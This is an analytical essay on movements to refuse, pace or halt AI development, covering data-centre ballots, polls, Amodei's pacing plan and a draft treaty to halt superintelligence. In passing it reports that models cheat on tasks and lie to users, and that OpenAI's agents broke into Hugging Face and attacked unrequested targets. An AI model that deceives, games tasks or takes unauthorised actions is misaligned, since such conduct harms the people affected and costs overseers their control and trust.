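The critics agree more about what is wrong than about what to do. Dignum has worked on AI since the 1980s and wants to govern it, preferably through international agencies. Her essay *The AI Paradox* says the real risk is that people give up responsibility by treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker. Birhane audits systems and datasets to hold their makers accountable. Hanna and Bender combine regulation and union bargaining with what they call strategic refusal, which includes declining to use the products.

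Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths, University of London, comes closest to refusing AI outright. In *Resisting AI* (2022) he argues that AI is harmful because of how it works. It finds correlations in data and sorts people by them, which lets institutions deny someone a benefit or a job without giving a reason that anyone could contest. In his view, better governance or fairer models would not change this, so he wants councils of workers and local people to be able to stop particular systems. He has since argued for "decomputing", or reducing society's dependence on large-scale computing, starting by resisting the biggest data centres.

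Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix share many of these complaints but think that opposing "AI" as one thing may backfire. The word covers both a giant language model and a small program that detects breast cancer in medical images. They argue that protesters who attack AI as a single force help companies sell it, because they confirm the companies' picture of something powerful and autonomous. Using one word for such different programs also helps companies defend their energy use. Jensen Huang has said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI", but the programs most useful for climate research are mostly far smaller than the models that fill his customers' data centres.

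Luccioni and LaCroix would apply ordinary laws on negligence, copyright and consumer protection to AI products, and write new laws for particular uses. They admire the Montreal Protocol on ozone because scientific panels reviewed its progress and proposed amendments for decades.

Their warning about protest is plausible, but they support it with an argument, not with measurements of how protests affect people's beliefs. They also go too far in claiming that policy intended to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the term does not refer to a unified class of technologies. Medicines are not a unified class either, yet governments regulate aspirin and chemotherapy under the same laws. Opponents of data centres avoid the problem by writing rules about megawatts, acres and gallons of water, which don't require a definition of AI.

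### Refusal in practice

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided with restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large sites. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

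States have begun to act as well. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, the first statewide pause in the country (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted development at $10 billion. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want pauses, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

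These campaigns have stopped some data centers from being built. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports the group's figures for the next quarter as 45 projects and $68 billion. The total for the two quarters is about 2 percent of the $10 trillion in Davis and Olson's title. At that rate it would reach a fifth in five years, which would matter a great deal if the projects stayed blocked. But the figures mix cancellations with delays, and a developer rejected by one town can try another.

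Local opposition does not always force a developer to build elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. OpenAI had announced a site there as part of Stargate, its data-centre programme. Operators can also run data centres without the local grid. Elon Musk's xAI relied on gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site, and other companies copied it despite protests and legal action over the pollution.

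Each town is in a similar position to the single AI company in the race claim, because its refusal may only send the project somewhere else. A pause across many states would be harder to escape, but it's uncertain how far voters would want to go. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. Someone who objects to a noisy data center in Ohio may be content for it to be built in Nevada, although voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused one too. So far the opposition has made frontier development slower and more expensive in some places, but otherwise it has mostly moved development elsewhere.

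Workers have had more success in controlling the use of AI than its development. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which Hollywood studios may not treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. The contract does not slow the development of AI models. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and Palantir, a defence contractor, took over the work, as one would expect from the race claim. In 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim over pirated books. The settlement is less than 0.1% of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hopes for, and it did not stop the company training models.

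Other people decline to take part. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85 percent of the visual artists polled refused to use generative AI. Some young Americans have formed Luddite clubs and given up their smartphones. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 onwards, largely because employers used the machines to undercut skilled workers' wages. The journalist Brian Merchant defended them in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). A few opponents of AI have turned to sabotage, throwing balloons full of acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. AI companies have lost some customers to the peaceful refusals, but none of this has visibly slowed the development of a frontier model.

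Schools can also refuse AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, an Education Week article from September 2026, reports that New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. These are the two largest school districts in the United States. Their decisions don't affect frontier development, and children can still use chatbots at home, but the decisions are good evidence against the claim that everyone must adopt AI or fall behind.

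### What the public wants

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls by The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov, and Fox News. Between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll, 2026 | Question, in brief | Sample | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
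|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 2,140 adults | 64% | 76% | 54% | Leaners counted with parties |
| Quinnipiac, September | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI until their safety can be evaluated, keep the pace, or move faster? | 1,202 adults | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
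| CBS News/YouGov, September | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 2,051 adults | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow) | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |

The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. Quinnipiac and CBS News both polled American adults in the second half of September, and their totals differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and gave people a reason to stop or slow down, which was so that someone could evaluate their safety first. CBS News gave no reason. Of the four polls with a party breakdown, it was the only one in which most Republicans did not want AI to slow down. Fox News asked about the use of AI, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

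Wanting slower AI development is also very different from wanting none. Only Quinnipiac and CBS News let people choose between slowing down and stopping, and in both polls most of the discontented respondents chose slowing down. Even the 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who chose stopping wanted a temporary stop. None of the five questions asked whether companies should give up advanced AI permanently, so McQuillan can't cite these majorities as support. Their views fit pacing best, which puts them at odds with a government that has rejected it.

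### Who should set the pace?

Amodei also wants pacing, and his plan relies on companies to begin it. In his reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Anthropic is winning that race and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

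Karpf's best example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators paid that much by the industry's own funders would hardly be independent, and that those paid a fifth of it would sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He would rather see the government enforce the law, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

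The best answer to Karpf is that only the companies are ready to start. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The president doesn't want a slowdown, and even a willing Congress would take months to write a law. Companies can let evaluators in now, and legislators can require it once they have seen it work, as Amodei has asked them to do. Karpf's point about banks is a strong argument for that requirement, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators out until then.

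Amodei's answer works less well against Khan's argument, because the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers without waiting for a new law. The slowness of politics is also partly deliberate. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the industry's behalf in the midterm elections, although Ruddock finds that it got little for its money.

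## The safety case for a halt, and whether a halt could hold

Karpf and Amodei disagree about who should set the pace of AI, but neither asks the industry to stop. Many safety campaigners do, because they think the systems it is trying to build could kill everyone. They reject inevitability as firmly as the critical scholars do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, calls it "a choice masquerading as fate" in *The choice before us* (2025). The campaigners' argument has three premises:

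1. Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods has a serious chance of causing human extinction.
2. Governments could halt its development.
3. A halt would reduce the danger by enough to justify its costs.

The case that advanced AI is dangerous starts with how developers make it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and no engineer can read a goal in them or put one there by hand. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. People can correct such failures in a chatbot but might not survive them in a superintelligence.

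Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50 percent. These figures are judgements, since nobody can measure how often superintelligence ends badly, but the case for a halt doesn't need an exact number. Nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people, so a sceptic has to be confident that the risk from AI is tiny.

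### What the campaigners want

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop, but no major lab paused.

In its October 2025 statement, the institute instead asked for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, with no end date. It wanted governments to lift the prohibition only once most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among them, which suggests how broad the support was.

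Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced by air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. The paper by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI contains a draft treaty for a halt that might last decades. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators, published a plan in 2024 to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years while countries set up institutions to oversee AI. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

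PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations calling for a treaty to pause development of the most powerful general AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. StopAI wants a permanent ban, and police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

### An option few people had examined

Campaigns like these were rare before 2023, even among people who expected AI to be deadly. In 2022 Grace described how such people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When that proved hard and somebody suggested stopping the dangerous kind, they would answer that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. She thought they held the two projects to different standards of ambition.

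She also suspected that people had a bad habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. They called a law worthless if it could not stop every dangerous project, even though stopping half of them would help, and they dismissed any delay that could not last forever.

Coordination doesn't always need a world government. Grace notes that almost nobody eats sand, though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would do them no good. If AI were very likely to kill its own makers, spreading good information might be nearly enough to stop them from building it. Most developers are not so pessimistic, so she also built a simple model of a race in which unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The rival spends nothing on safety but gets half the benefit of your safety work. With the other numbers she chose, you do best to spend everything on safety, although you will then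 certainly lose the race. Grace says the model is probably not very good. Still, it shows that you can't conclude you must race just because others are racing, without first estimating the risks and benefits.

She concluded only that the first guess about slowing down should be "probably", and that people should think before ruling it out. Many then did, and Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA* that safety advocates put much more effort into a global pause from about 2023. He now worries that newer advocates have no plan for a world in which the race continues.

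### Would a halt help?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", meaning the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A halt provides only restraint, so its value depends largely on whether people use the time to improve the other two.

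Amodei rejected the 2023 pause for this reason. He likens pausing to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. When effective altruists debated a pause online in 2023, opponents similarly argued that alignment researchers before 2020 had no general-purpose model to study, and that their theories had turned out to be of little use.

This is a good argument against halting before there is anything to study, but researchers could still study today's models if training stopped now. Governments can negotiate treaties and count chips without a capable model, and they would have had fewer chips to count in 2023. A later halt would therefore be better for safety research, but an earlier one would be easier to verify. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so anyone who waits for the best moment to halt may miss it.

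The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's pacing measures would gain. If developers waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model in AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would gain about two weeks. Its six-week delay to a training run gains only two or three days, because other research continued. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small needs many years, so he wants to pause AI research now. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also argues for stopping. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down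 a little is not enough and the driver needs to stop the car.

#### The overhang

Opponents of a pause reply that stopping could make the eventual restart more dangerous. Suppose the compute used for the largest training runs would have grown fourfold a year. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips, their first run afterwards could use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much compute as their last, and researchers would have no chance to learn from the models in between. The computing capacity that builds up unused during the pause is called an overhang.

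The size of the jump depends on what else stops. If nobody adds chips, and the chips a given budget buys improve 1.4-fold a year, the jump over two years is 1.4 × 1.4, or about twofold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability threefold a year. If research on algorithms continued at that rate, it would multiply either jump by nine.

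| During a two-year pause in training | Algorithm research stops | Algorithm research continues |
|---|---|---|
| Only chip efficiency improves | about 2-fold | about 18-fold |
| Developers keep adding chips | 16-fold | 144-fold |

The growth rates for chips are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The overhang is a strong objection to a pause that stops only training, as the 2023 letter largely would have, but a weak one to a halt that also covers chips and research. Even the 144-fold jump would only take developers to where they would have been without a pause, so the danger is its suddenness. Regulators could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit in steps, if they were still in charge when the pause ended. If the pause ended because a country withdrew, the jump would come in the middle of a race.

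#### The cost of waiting

A halt also postpones the benefits of AI. The case for speed is strongest if a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If a halt reduced the chance of extinction from 50 to 10 percent, it would save 3.2 billion of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, which would justify more than fifty years of delay. If it reduced the chance from 10 to 8 percent, it would save 160 million, which would justify less than three. Counting future generations would justify a much longer wait. So people who agree that the risk is 10 percent can still disagree about a ten-year halt if they disagree about how much safer it would make AI.

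Some fear that the delay would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy argued that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, and the money might not return, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

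Nuclear power, where costs rose after construction slowed, is some evidence that an industry can stall for decades. But wolajacy's own premise supports a delay better than a permanent end. If chips kept improving by 1.4 times a year, a fixed budget would buy ten times as much compute after seven years and a thousand times as much after about twenty. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) had already dismissed the worry that a halt would be permanent, comparing it to refusing to be put out when you are on fire in case you can never get warm again.

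If a pause would make investment collapse, as some fear, that also weakens the overhang argument, because nobody would pay to stockpile chips during the pause.

### Could a halt hold?

A single company could start a halt. Alexander opposes a company stopping alone regardless of what its rivals do, because a careful company that gives up its lead cannot use it for alignment research at the end. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version, in which a leading company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. This limits what the company loses if it is wrong about its rivals, and in an assurance game it gives them a reason to hold back too. But the pause would not last unless rivals joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months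 if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the two countries paused together.

They therefore propose a coalition, led by those two countries, that would eventually cover the world. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. People could keep using existing AI, and regulators could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. The treaty would have to work in five steps.

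To find AI chips, intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, watch electricity use and reward whistleblowers. New chips are fairly easy to trace because few factories make them, but chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that go undetected, so finding 99 percent may not be enough. If a country with two million Nvidia H100 chips hid 1 percent of them, it would have 20,000, which could complete a banned training run in under a day.

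Within 120 days, every country would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared data centre. It would register the chips there, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The register would give inspectors something to check, but a government that wants to cheat will leave its secret site off the list, and each side will suspect the other of doing so.

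**Checking the workloads.** Before a training run above 10²², a developer would hand over its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and could allow only techniques on an agreed list. They would have to work on site because there is no reliable way to verify remotely what today's chips are doing. It can also be hard to tell training from ordinary use, since much modern training consists of a model attempting tasks repeatedly. Inspection would also give rivals access to each other's most valuable commercial secrets.

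Under the draft, a council made up at first of the United States and China would approve surprise inspections of suspicious sites. Since the council can act only by consensus, the draft seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member requested in the convention's first twenty-five years.

Penalties for breaching the treaty would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could end with physical action to disrupt a project. This might well deter a small country. Nobody could punish America or China in the same way, so each would be relying on the other's wish to avoid a renewed race. Anyone who cheated could also move fast, because the treaty leaves the chips intact. If the chips were destroyed, a country would need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they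 already use.

#### The shrinking training run

All five steps become harder as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model would take a thousand times the permitted compute today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a permitted run could produce that model in a little over six years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed for training fell at that rate, the limit would fail in under three years. Epoch's figure is for the cost of running models, so it may overstate the problem, but even the slower rate is too fast for a treaty meant to last decades. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers.

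Scher and colleagues recognize this, which is why they would also ban research into better algorithms. They argue that such a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and governments can interview them. That argument was more convincing in November 2025 than it is now. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer of 2026. To detect research done by AI, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty must control the use of models as well as their training, and that this would be more invasive.

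Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and that delay would weaken it. Governments have not adopted it, so by that reasoning it is already weaker. Large data centres are still conspicuous and expensive, so a halt of a few years looks technically possible if the US and Chinese governments both want it. A halt of decades would also require lasting control over research and the use of AI, which nobody has shown how to achieve. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for either halt does not yet exist.

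### The quarrel over extinction warnings

Many critical scholars distrust the whole safety argument because AI developers such as Altman and Musk have also warned that AI could destroy humanity. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that such warnings present the developers as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need vast investment and little regulation to protect everyone from their own product. He says governments meanwhile neglect workers such as those in warehouses whose movements are dictated by an algorithm. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

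Their account fits people who cite the danger as a reason to build first, as Altman did in 2015. It fits MIRI badly, because a company gains no authority from a treaty that bans its main project. O'Sullivan's own example also weakens his argument. He complains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models. That may have been the wrong priority, but it burdened those developers.

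El Louadi also argues that the danger is speculative, because by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement or a seriously misaligned AI with aims of its own. This argument is weaker now that AI speeds up AI research and OpenAI's agents have attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. Neither development proves that superintelligence would be lethal, but the warnings no longer rest on theory alone.

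The critics' better objection is that a treaty that tracks researchers and gives two governments a veto over everyone's AI would concentrate power too. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

In practice the two camps can agree on a good deal. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in New Orleans that led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March. Its supporters include ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, both signed it. El Louadi cites Whittaker to support his claim about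 distraction.

The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until both conditions are met, and says that AI must not be designed to improve itself autonomously. It also opposes AI monopolies and industry influence over regulation, and would make developers legally liable for defects. Each camp therefore signed a text that includes the other's main demand. However, signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, and the text does not provide for chip limits or inspectors.

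They may still want different things. Union testimony to the Minnesota legislature, citing the AFL-CIO's principles, says that "Harmful AI is not inevitable", which leaves room for AI that serves workers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also spoke of AI's "incredible opportunities" when he launched the declaration. A proof that superintelligence was safe would remove MIRI's main reason for a halt, but it would not settle who should own the system or whether workers wanted it. The public could still refuse it under the declaration's second condition.
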